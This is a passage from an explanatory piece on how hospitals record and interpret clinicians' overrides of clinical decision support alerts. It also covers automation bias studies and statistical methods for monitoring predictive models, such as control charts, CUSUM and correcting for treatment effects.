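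For the metformin order, a typical audit log would show that the doctor opened the chart at 9:12 and entered the order at 9:14. It probably wouldn't show that a warning appeared in between, what it was about, or why she went ahead. A developer could write overrides into the log, but there is no common practice for this. Lyle (2019) asked on HL7's forum, in *Override*, whether an override should be stored as an audit event, and the reply was that each implementation could decide.

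Suppose the doctor overrides the warning because a newer test shows that the patient's kidneys have recovered. The table shows a filled-in record of the override and compares what each source would hold. The message column assumes that the warning came from an outside service.

| Item | Entry | Feedback data under HTI-1 | CDS Hooks message | Typical security audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Metformin kidney warning | Yes | Card identifier only | No |
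| Action taken | Overrode | Yes | Yes | Only the order itself |
| User's feedback | "New test shows recovery" | Yes, if she gives any | Yes, if she gives any | No |
| User | Dr. Rivera | Yes | No | Yes |
| Date | 2 June 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Location | Ward 4 West | Yes | No | Perhaps the computer |
| Time | 9:14:22 | Optional | Yes, as 14:14:22 | Yes |
| Patient | Patient number | Optional | No, but the service may match the card to its request | Yes |
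| Kidney estimate | 27 | Optional | No | No |
| Threshold and rule version | 30, version 3 | Optional | No | No |
| What happened to the patient | No harm by discharge | Optional | No | No |

The two times are the same moment. CDS Hooks uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is five hours ahead of Chicago in June, so an analyst who combines the sources without converting the times would place the override well after the order.

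If the feedback data contain only the six required fields, the audit log can sometimes show which patient the override belongs to. An analyst would look for a metformin order that Dr. Rivera entered on 2 June from Ward 4 West. If she entered just one, the match is fairly safe. If she entered three, the analyst has to guess among them or open all three charts and look for a kidney estimate below 30.

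## What override rates and reasons reveal about an alert

An analyst with a year of override records will usually start with the override rate, the share of displayed alerts that clinicians overrode. The rate is often high, but it isn't enough to judge an alert by, because a useful alert can have a high rate and a bad one can have a low rate.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Researchers have been finding high override rates for more than twenty years. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2005) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of drug safety alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts and found an overall override rate of 79.8 percent,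 with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent. The reviews cover different alerts, so they can't establish a trend, but they give no sign that the rate has fallen much.

*Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026), a Canadian study, counted 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, and clinicians overrode 98 percent of them. Pharmacists saw more of these alerts than any other group, and some may have been seeing warnings the prescriber had already considered. The researchers also compared the records of 65 overrides with patients' charts. Only 88 percent of the records matched, because some of the alerts were missing from the charts.

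A few alerts can produce a large share of a hospital's overrides. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic over six months in 2023, excluding drug interaction and allergy warnings. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those 11 about 95 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the rest.

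The most frequent alert was a reminder to verify which drugs a patient had been taking before admission. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff took no action 99 percent of the time. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and the reminder appeared whenever a physician opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Most of those physicians probably didn't object to the advice, since a colleague was about to follow it. Another alert asked nurses to arrange a suicide assessment if the patient's long-term problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for admission. Nurses overrode it 98 percent of the time.

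Override rates for the same alert can also vary widely between clinics. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37 percent of the 2,361 alerts, but the rate was 4 percent in emergency care (3 of 75 alerts), 52 percent in family and internal medicine, and 57 percent in rheumatology.

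The patient's history seems to explain much of the difference. Doctors overrode 60 percent of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and the remaining figures imply a rate of 4 percent (37 of 949) for everyone else. A doctor has a reason to override the alert if the patient has taken the drug for years without trouble, but an emergency doctor seeing a new patient lacks that reason.

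Override rates also depend on how an alert is designed. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital system with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 percent of the orders they applied to, warnings stopped 54 percent, and reminders stopped 1 percent. The levels covered different kinds of problem, so design can't explain the whole gap. Still, a hospital could probably lower an override rate by making the alert harder to dismiss, without making it more accurate.

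### How often reviewers agree with the override

Reviewers have to read patients' charts to judge whether clinicians were right to override an alert. The best-known study to do this, by Nanji and colleagues (2018), covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Clinicians there overrode nearly 340,000 alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a federal agency's summary of the study. Nanji and colleagues judged about 60 percent of the overrides appropriate, but the share varied widely by type of alert.

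| Type of alert | Share of overrides that were appropriate |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Patient allergy | 96.5% |
| Substitution from the hospital's preferred drug list | 82.5% |
| Substitution because of the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Substitution because of kidney function | 2.2% |

The last row suggests that doctors may not usually have a good reason to dismiss a warning like the metformin one. AHRQ PSNet cautions that the study covers one hospital with an older, homegrown ordering system, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. Still, a hospital that finds many overrides of a kidney warning should read some charts before blaming the warning.

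Other reviewers have reached quite different totals. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* (2013) found 68 percent of 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care appropriate. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) examined 382 alerts for drugs with high override rates and found only 7.3 percent clinically relevant. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the inappropriate share ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent. Some of that spread must come from differences between the alerts and some from the reviewers, who may disagree about what counts as a good reason. A hospital therefore can't apply a typical figure to its own alerts.

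There is much less evidence on whether overrides are appropriate than on how often they occur, presumably because software can count overrides but a person has to read the charts to judge them. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews, of which ten reported override rates but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Evidence on clinical outcomes is scarcer still, since only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed them.

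### Does a high override rate show a bad alert?

The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Each recorded override is a refusal of the advice.
2. Clinicians refuse advice mainly because it is wrong for the patient.
3. An alert with a high override rate is therefore usually wrong.
4. An alert that is usually wrong does more harm than good, so the hospital should remove it.

In many recorded overrides, the doctor still plans to follow up on the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) describes a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Doctors overrode it 742 times out of 1,243, or 60 percent. For 650 of those overrides, they chose a reason that said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Repeating a blood pressure reading before changing a drug is a sensible response to the alert.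 The reasons record only what the doctors intended, though, and some may have forgotten their plan by the end of the visit.

In *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes*, a Geneva study, Simona, Lourenço and colleagues (2026) followed up on 154 patients whose doctors had overridden a warning that the patient's drugs could together cause a dangerous heart rhythm. The alert window offered only "continue" and "cancel". Within a week, 138 of the patients had an electrocardiogram (ECG), which detects the problem. Three had their drugs changed, each after the ECG showed a prolonged QT interval.

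It is unclear how many of the ECGs the alerts prompted. This risk was the stated reason for only five of them, and hospital patients have ECGs for many other reasons. The alerts could also have been more precise, since nearly half would not have appeared if the software had ignored drugs prescribed only as needed. Simona and colleagues found no cases of the rhythm disorder that the alerts warn about during the patients' hospital stays.

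A high override rate could mean that an alert is poor or that clinicians are responding poorly to a good one, and the rate alone can't distinguish the two. In Nanji and colleagues' study, clinicians were nearly always right to override duplicate drug alerts and nearly always wrong to override kidney alerts.

The fourth step does not account for what is at stake. Consider two invented alerts that each appear 1,000 times, and assume for simplicity that an override is wrong exactly when the alert is correct. Alert A is correct 80 times, and clinicians override it 900 times, 10 of them wrongly. Alert B is correct 400 times, and clinicians override it 500 times, 200 of them wrongly.

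| | Alert A | Alert B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts that clinicians followed | 70 | 200 |
| Correct alerts that clinicians overrode | 10 | 200 |
| False alerts that clinicians overrode | 890 | 300 |
| False alerts that clinicians followed | 30 | 300 |
| Override rate | 90% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 40% |
| Share of overrides that were mistakes | 1% | 40% |

B has a much better override rate than A and is correct five times as often, but it leads to 20 times as many mistaken overrides because clinicians respond to it so badly. They override half of its correct alerts and half of its false ones, which is no better than tossing a coin. With A, they override 97 percent of the false alerts but only 13 percent of the correct ones.

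A's high rate does reflect a problem, since clinicians have to close 890 false warnings, but 70 patients benefit from A. The interruptions may well be worth it if A warns of a fatal drug combination, but probably not if it warns of a mild rash. The hospital could try to make A more selective. For B, it would also need to find out why clinicians can't recognize a correct alert, perhaps because the window leaves out the laboratory result that would convince them.

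A hospital that removed alert A because of its override rate would lose those 70 useful warnings and do nothing about B's 200 mistaken overrides. Even an alert that most doctors consider useless can be hard to remove safely. *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (van der Sijs et al., 2008) found that switching off drug interaction alerts for a whole hospital was problematic, because physicians differ in what they know about drugs and departments differ in how routinely they monitor patients.

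### What typed comments add

A typed override comment can show why an alert is going wrong, which an override rate can't. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues tested this in *Cranky comments* (2019) at Partners HealthCare, a Boston health system, after a student noticed that some override comments sounded angry. For each of the 120 alert rules that had received at least ten comments over nearly two years, they read up to 50 comments and compared them with patients' charts and the rule's logic.

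Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, meaning the alert appeared at least once when, under the rule's own logic, it shouldn't have. Another 13 worked as written but didn't account for something important in the chart. These 75 rules were 27 percent of the 282 that showed an alert during the period.

One broken rule concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The warning was supposed to appear if potassium was below 3.0 or if nobody had measured it for 90 days. Doctors complained that it appeared for patients with normal results, such as 4.3. The investigators found that the rule misfired when the potassium field contained a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", meaning the blood cells in the sample had burst. After the team corrected the rule, alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

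Another alert recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, for patients already taking one. The software had filed their drug, carvedilol, under a related class that the rule didn't check. "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" one doctor wrote. A third rule called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, an immune-suppressing drug, even if they used it only as eye drops.

Comments can also uncover faults that a rule has had since the hospital turned it on. A team that only watches for sudden changes in the number of alerts would miss these faults, because a rule that was always broken may produce a steady number of alerts.

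A large hospital may have too many comments to read, so Aaron and colleagues tried three ways of ranking the rules to find faulty ones. Ranking them by how often an alert drew a comment did worse than a random order, with 8 faulty rules in the top 20 instead of the expected 12 or 13. Ranking them by the share of comments with words or punctuation that suggested frustration put 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A statistical classifier found 17 but took far more work to prepare. Because the comments averaged only 25 characters, the hospital decided that staff could read all of them every day, with the frustrated ones highlighted.

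The 27 percent figure counts a rule as broken after a single misfire, so some of the 62 may have worked nearly all the time. The researchers also didn't examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, some of which were probably faulty too. The method depends on doctors taking the time to type useful comments.

Hospitals can collect comments on predictive tools too, even though HTI-1 doesn't require the software to support it. *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best practice advisory data* (2025) used ChatGPT to sort 778 typed entries from a pilot at Stanford Hospital, where an alert called doctors and nurses together when a patient's score on an Epic deterioration model passed 65. The staff recorded what was wrong with the patient and what they did about it, which is more useful for judging the score than a click on "override" would be.

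### Careless reasons and alert fatigue

Many recorded reasons are less informative than the comments in Boston. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) covers two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7 percent of overrides, and for 43.3 percent the recorded reason was "physician approved override", which doesn't explain why the physician approved it. Of the entries clinicians typed themselves, 68 percent were nonsense.

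Even a plausible reason may not explain why a doctor overrode an alert. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed. A doctor who overrides the metformin warning might choose that reason because she plans to repeat the kidney test next week, or because it is first on the menu.

Alert fatigue makes these records even harder to interpret. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026), overriding can become a habit, and clinicians then overlook even the occasional alert that could prevent harm. If so, an alert's override rate depends partly on all the other alerts. Doctors who close alert A 900 times might close alert B out of habit too, and the hospital could then improve the response to B by fixing A.

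Alert fatigue is hard to demonstrate. Of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, only one defined a measure of it, and that measure was the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues argue that if fatigue were the main cause of overrides, clinicians would override different types of alert at similar rates. The painkiller warning also gives good reason for doubt, because doctors overrode 60 percent of alerts for one group of patients and 4 percent for another, which would be unlikely if they were clicking without thinking.

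Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a lasting fall from an earlier baseline in the share of alerts that clinicians handle appropriately, after allowing for other causes. Nobody has yet validated this measure, and it would require repeated chart reviews. Using it would at least avoid attributing unrelated changes to fatigue. At Mayo, overrides of an alert about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023. The technical team found no fault in the alert, but the clinic had ended universal masking at around the same time.

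### When clinicians follow wrong advice

A low override rate can be just as misleading. If staff in the Michigan study had acted on every alert from Epic's first sepsis model, the override rate would have been zero, even though about seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. Several experiments have tested it by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice.

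In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), clinicians read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely each of three causes was. They saw two of the cases without AI, to establish a baseline (HealthDay, 2023). Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model.

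The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* notes that the explanations explicitly showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but they still did little to help the clinicians.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experienced clinicians too, though less than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

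Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received unaltered recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment.

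That average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and only about 70 percent of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

Matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice is a better goal for clinicians than overriding more often across the board. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians considerably, though biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the team behind the Pakistani trial, calls this goal trust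 calibration. The responses to alert A are well calibrated in this sense, while those to alert B aren't calibrated at all.

The direction of these effects is consistent enough to take seriously, but their size may not carry over to hospitals. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomized trials of language models have used fixed written cases. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, but she is also busier than a study volunteer.

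Override records are poorly suited to detecting cases in which clinicians follow a false alert, because the software logs these as acceptances. If a hospital carefully reviewed all 500 overrides of alert B, it would find the 200 mistaken overrides but miss the 300 false alerts that clinicians followed.

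## How hospitals can use the records to monitor a model

To monitor a model, a hospital needs to know what happened to every patient the model scored, including those who triggered no alert. It also has to account for treatment, because a good response to an alert can prevent the predicted event and make a correct alert look like a false alarm.

### Joining outputs, responses and outcomes

Suppose a hospital uses a model that estimates each patient's risk of needing intensive care within 24 hours and shows an alert when the risk reaches 20 percent. To monitor the model, an analyst starts by saving every score with its time, the model version and the threshold. She includes scores below 20 percent because a log of alerts doesn't include the patients the model missed.

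She then matches each alert with the staff's response. For an evidence-based alert, she could use the feedback export required since 1 January 2025, if it includes a patient number and a time. For a predictive model like this one, she depends on whatever the product logs.

Outcomes usually take the most work. The hospital has to decide in advance what counts (a transfer to intensive care, a death, or either) and how soon after the score it must happen. Choosing the time window after seeing the results could make the model look better or worse. Some outcomes also involve a wait, since a prediction of readmission within 30 days can't be judged until the 30 days are over.

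One patient can account for many rows in the records. If a model recalculates every 15 minutes, it may raise six alerts overnight for a patient who moves to intensive care in the morning. That is six correct predictions if the hospital counts alerts, but only one if it counts patients. Counting patients is usually the better way to measure accuracy, while counting alerts better reflects the burden on staff.

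The analyst also has to check whether a score came early enough to be useful. A sepsis score that rises after a doctor has ordered a blood culture is of little use to the doctor, but counting such late scores can make a model look better than it is. In an example from the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases, but in only 63 percent using data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 percent using data from before they ordered a blood culture. To avoid this error, the analyst needs the times of both orders and scores.

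### What each measure shows

Suppose the model scores 2,000 patients in three months and flags 200 of them. Later, 100 of the 2,000 patients need intensive care, including 60 the model flagged. Its positive predictive value is 30 percent (60 of 200). Its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flagged, is 60 percent (60 of 100).

The hospital can calculate the positive predictive value from the outcomes of the flagged patients alone. It needs every patient's outcome to calculate sensitivity, because the 40 patients the model missed never triggered an alert and so can't appear in any record of responses.

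Alert volume is the number of alerts shown in a period, and the response rate is the share of those alerts with any recorded response. If the 200 flagged patients produced 260 alerts and staff responded to 195, the response rate is 75 percent. An override counts as a response, so a high rate doesn't mean staff agreed with the alerts. A low rate limits what anyone can learn from the responses. According to the same commentary, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

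A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event happens. Of 400 patients with a predicted risk of about 10 percent, around 40 should need intensive care. If 60 do, the model underestimates risk for patients like these, even if its average prediction across all patients is correct. A badly calibrated model can still rank patients well. If a fault doubled every predicted risk, the sickest patients would still have the highest scores and the AUC wouldn't change, but many more patients would cross the 20 percent threshold.

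A hospital should also calculate these measures for separate groups of patients. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 patients needed an interpreter. Thirty of them later needed intensive care, and the model had flagged 12 of those 30, a sensitivity of 40 percent. Among the other patients, it had flagged 48 of the 70 who needed intensive care, or 69 percent. Chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap, but with only 30 cases, the true sensitivity for patients who need an interpreter could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 58 percent. An analyst who compares twenty groups should also expect to find a gap or two by chance.

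The table shows which measures a hospital could calculate for an evidence-based alert from the certified feedback data alone.

| Measure | Available from the six required fields? | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides as a share of recorded responses | Yes, if the software records every response | Nothing |
| Alert volume | No | A log of every alert shown |
| Response rate | No | A log of every alert shown |
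| Positive predictive value | No | Outcomes of flagged patients |
| Sensitivity | No | Outcomes of all eligible patients, flagged or not |
| Calibration (for tools that predict a risk) | No | Every predicted risk and every outcome |
| Overrides over time, by ward or by user | Yes | Nothing |
| Any measure by patient group | No | Patient numbers and demographic data |

A hospital can use the required fields to see, for example, that overrides on one ward have doubled since March, but the fields don't show whether the alerts on that ward were correct.

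### Control charts

Every measure varies a little from week to week. A control chart helps an analyst tell a real change from this ordinary variation. It plots the measure over time against limits that the measure should rarely cross if nothing has changed.

Suppose an alert has appeared about 100 times a week for a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 10. Analysts often set limits three standard deviations either side of the average, in this case 70 and 130. If the alert appears only 64 times one week, it has fallen below the lower limit, and somebody should find out why.

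A small but lasting change may never cross those limits. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can detect it by adding up small deviations over time. The analyst might ignore the first 5 alerts of each week's shortfall and add up the rest. If the weekly count drops to 90 and stays there, the total grows by 5 each week and passes a limit of 40 in the ninth week, even though no single count comes near 70.

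Tighter limits reveal faults sooner but cause more false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, the count for a properly working alert crosses a limit by chance about once in 370 weeks, if the counts follow a normal distribution. At that rate, a hospital with 200 alerts would have about 28 false alarms a year to investigate.

For a predictive model, the hospital also has to choose what to chart. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare three options for a model that predicts readmission:

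- **Average predictive values.** The hospital checks that the positive predictive value stays above a minimum, along with the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged patients who don't have the event. Managers can understand this easily, but a decline in one group of patients may not affect the average.
- **Predictive values for each group.** This can reveal such a decline, but it takes more data, and the analyst has to allow for making many comparisons.
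- **Overconfident predictions for any kind of patient.** This is the strictest test and can detect a problem soonest. An alarm is harder to interpret, though, because it may concern very few patients or a flaw the model has had from the start.

The AUC is easy to interpret but slow to reveal a problem. A month of bad predictions from a sepsis model could lead to deaths, so a hospital would be sensible to accept some extra false alarms to detect problems sooner.

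### The amiodarone reminder

Even a simple count of alerts can uncover serious faults. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One involved amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that commonly disturbs the thyroid. The software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test if a patient had taken the drug for at least a year and hadn't had the test in the past year. In November 2009, the software's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder.

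Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so the reminder still appeared for them. It never appeared for patients who started later under the new code, but nobody could have noticed in the first year because none of them was due for one yet. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as some patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and new patients started it.

Wright found the fault by luck in February 2013, when he was demonstrating the software and the reminder failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. The hospital fixed the rule the next day. Over more than three years, the reminder had appeared 23,519 times instead of the expected 33,293, a shortfall of 9,774. The number of patients affected was probably smaller, because one patient can trigger the same reminder many times.

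Override records would have been no help, because a doctor can't override a reminder that doesn't appear.

The discovery prompted the team to graph how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared. A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead stood out because it had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011, while similar reminders for children of other ages continued normally. Someone had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking status to the rule, apparently by accident, and left the values blank. The software treated the blank conditions as false, so the rule couldn't trigger a reminder. Over 850 days, about 177,000 reminders failed to appear. The edit wasn't in the hospital's manual change log, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened.

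A control chart would probably have caught the lead fault soon after the reminders slowed. The amiodarone fault would have been much harder to catch, because its alerts declined slowly and the hospital's alert numbers normally grew over time. A better measure would have been the share of eligible patients for whom the reminder appeared. The hospital would have had to identify those patients without the faulty rule, for example from prescriptions that listed the drug by name.

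Staff noticed excess alerts much faster than missing ones. When a software upgrade produced about 859,000 extra alerts, including a suggestion to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, many users reported it immediately. Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee clinical software, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. User reports were how 24 had found out, while only 6 named reviews of performance reports. The sample was small and not representative, but hospitals that rely on complaints will probably miss many silent failures.

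Wright and colleagues saw ONC's 2015 proposal to record responses to alerts as an important baseline, but they also wanted monitoring tools that work across patients. The export required since January 2025 partly meets this need for evidence-based alerts.

### How treatment hides a model's accuracy

Counting alerts can reveal that a rule has stopped working. To learn whether a model's predictions are right, a hospital has to compare them with patient outcomes. Those outcomes depend partly on how clinicians responded to the predictions.

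Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients and correctly predicts that their average risk of a serious complication is 30 percent without extra treatment. Clinicians act on the alerts for 600 patients, whose true risk is 40 percent, and treatment halves that risk. They override the alerts for the other 400, whose true risk is 15 percent.

| Group | Patients | True risk without treatment | Events expected without treatment | Events observed | Observed rate |
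|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians acted | 600 | 40% | 240 | 120 | 20% |
| Clinicians overrode | 400 | 15% | 60 | 60 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 180 | 18% |

The model predicted complications in 30 percent of patients, but the hospital sees them in only 18 percent because clinicians prevented 120 complications. The hospital could easily misread this gap as a sign that the model overestimates risk. If it then adjusted the model to predict 18 percent, some future patients would fall below the alert threshold, and clinicians might not treat those who need it.

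Override records help hospitals separate the two groups. The outcomes of the 400 overridden patients alone are not a fair test of the model, even though these patients received no extra treatment. Clinicians chose them well, picking patients who were less likely than the rest of the 1,000 to have a complication. Only 15 percent had one, so judging the model by this group would make it look even worse.

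Whether this comparison misleads depends on the individual scores. If the model predicted 15 percent for the overridden patients and 40 percent for the others, the analyst can see that its predictions match the results in the overridden group. The comparison misleads if the model predicted about 30 percent for everyone and the clinicians knew something that wasn't in the data, perhaps that a patient was sitting up and eating breakfast.

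The same problem affects other measures. According to the 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues, when clinicians tend to treat patients with high predicted risks, the observed positive predictive value is too low and the negative predictive value is too high. In their example, a clinician who sees a high risk of readmission can book a follow-up appointment within five days. If those appointments prevent readmissions, the model will appear less accurate as clinicians trust it more.

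Other biases can make a model look better than it is. Doctors may order more tests for patients the model flags and find more disease in them, while the same disease goes undiagnosed in patients it didn't flag. A hospital may also be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model previously labelled high risk, so the prediction can contribute to the predicted outcome.

### Correcting for treatment

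The simplest correction uses a known treatment effect. If good trials show that the treatment halves the risk, the analyst can double the 120 events among treated patients and add the 60 among the others to get the correct total of 300. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the assumed effect. If she assumed that treatment cuts the risk by a third, she would estimate 240 events and wrongly conclude that the model overestimates risk.

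Hospitals can also study only untreated patients, comparing those with similar scores. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can work under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same score, the clinicians' choice of whom to treat is unrelated to the patients' underlying risk. If the choice also depends on other recorded facts, such as age or a laboratory result, the analyst can compare patients who match on those facts too. Typed override reasons may help the analyst judge whether the condition holds. A reason such as "Looks well, eating and walking" suggests that the doctor relied on something missing from the data, so the condition probably doesn't hold.

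The other condition is that clinicians' choices about which predictions to override bias the results by the same amount over time. Suppose the model predicts a 30 percent risk of a complication for every patient, and each month 15 percent of overridden patients have one. The analyst can't tell from this whether the model is accurate, but she can watch for changes. If the rate among overridden patients rises to 25 percent while their scores and the clinicians' habits stay the same, the model has probably started to underestimate risk.

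Clinicians' habits often change, however. Suppose that after a year they trust the model more and override only 200 of the 1,000 alerts, and that the patients in those 200 cases have a true risk of 8 percent. The rate among overridden patients falls from 15 to 8 percent and may set off an alarm, even though the model is as accurate as before. Growing trust can also delay the discovery of a real fault, because it leaves fewer untreated patients to study.

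Analysts can instead weight the untreated patients to represent everyone. If clinicians leave one in four patients of a certain kind untreated, each of those untreated patients counts four times. This requires a good estimate of the chance of treatment for each kind of patient, and Feng and colleagues doubt that hospitals can estimate it reliably while clinicians' trust in the model keeps changing. Weighting also works badly when clinicians treat nearly everyone. If they treat 98 of 100 similar patients, each of the other two counts 50 times, and one complication can greatly change the result.

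Random assignment deals with the problem most directly, since clinicians no longer choose who goes untreated. A hospital could randomly assign patients with a high predicted risk of readmission to either an early follow-up appointment or the usual discharge. Many ethics committees would presumably accept that if the benefit of the appointments was uncertain, but they shouldn't accept withholding antibiotics from patients who probably have sepsis.

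A cheaper option is to run the model silently before turning on its alerts. Clinicians still treat patients on their own judgment, but they don't see the scores and so can't react to them. The results give the hospital a baseline, which becomes less useful as patients and practices change. For a hospital with one or two analysts, a silent test followed by regular comparisons within score ranges is probably more realistic than weighting or a permanent trial.

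### A sepsis tool and the clinicians who responded to it

Adams and colleagues (2022) used clinicians' responses to alerts to evaluate the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis detection system developed at Johns Hopkins. The system recorded whether and when clinicians confirmed each alert. When they confirmed it within three hours, the patient was 18.7 percent less likely to die in the hospital, after statistical adjustment.

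*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates this study at serious risk of bias because it compares patients whose care teams responded promptly with patients whose teams didn't. For example, teams may respond faster on well-staffed shifts, and patients on those shifts may do better anyway.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 patients with alerts arrive on well-staffed shifts, where 10 percent die and staff confirm 80 percent of alerts promptly. Another 1,000 arrive on short-staffed shifts, where 15 percent die and staff confirm 40 percent promptly. Suppose also that prompt confirmation has no effect on whether a patient dies. Among the 1,200 patients with prompt confirmation, 140 die, or 11.7 percent. Among the other 800, 110 die, or 13.8 percent. Prompt confirmation would still appear to reduce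 the death rate by 15 percent.

Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but adjustment can't remove the effect of anything they didn't measure. The bias could also run the other way. If staff respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, who are more likely to die, the true benefit would be larger than 18.7 percent. The study is good evidence that prompt responses are associated with survival, but much weaker evidence that the alerts saved lives.

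Other evidence also suggests that TREWS helped. Feng and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians ordered antibiotics more often and sooner with the system, which could plausibly save lives. The increase in orders is also a reason to keep monitoring, because overusing antibiotics does harm. The same research found that clinicians' willingness to engage with an alert depended on their earlier experience with the system, so the group of patients who receive prompt responses may change from year to year.

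The review also describes a before-and-after study that found a 17 percent relative reduction in deaths with a different sepsis model. That design doesn't depend on which clinicians chose to respond. The researchers adjusted for the mix and number of patients, the season and existing trends, but another improvement in care around the same time could still explain part of the result.

### Recent monitoring studies

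Hospitals have had suitable statistical methods for years, but few seem to use them routinely. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review that found only 9 percent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after launch. They want hospitals to run separate statistical tests for changes in the data and for declines in accuracy. Separate tests are useful because a change in the patients doesn't always make a model worse. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in September 2026, finds many proposed techniques but few recent reports on monitoring systems in operation.

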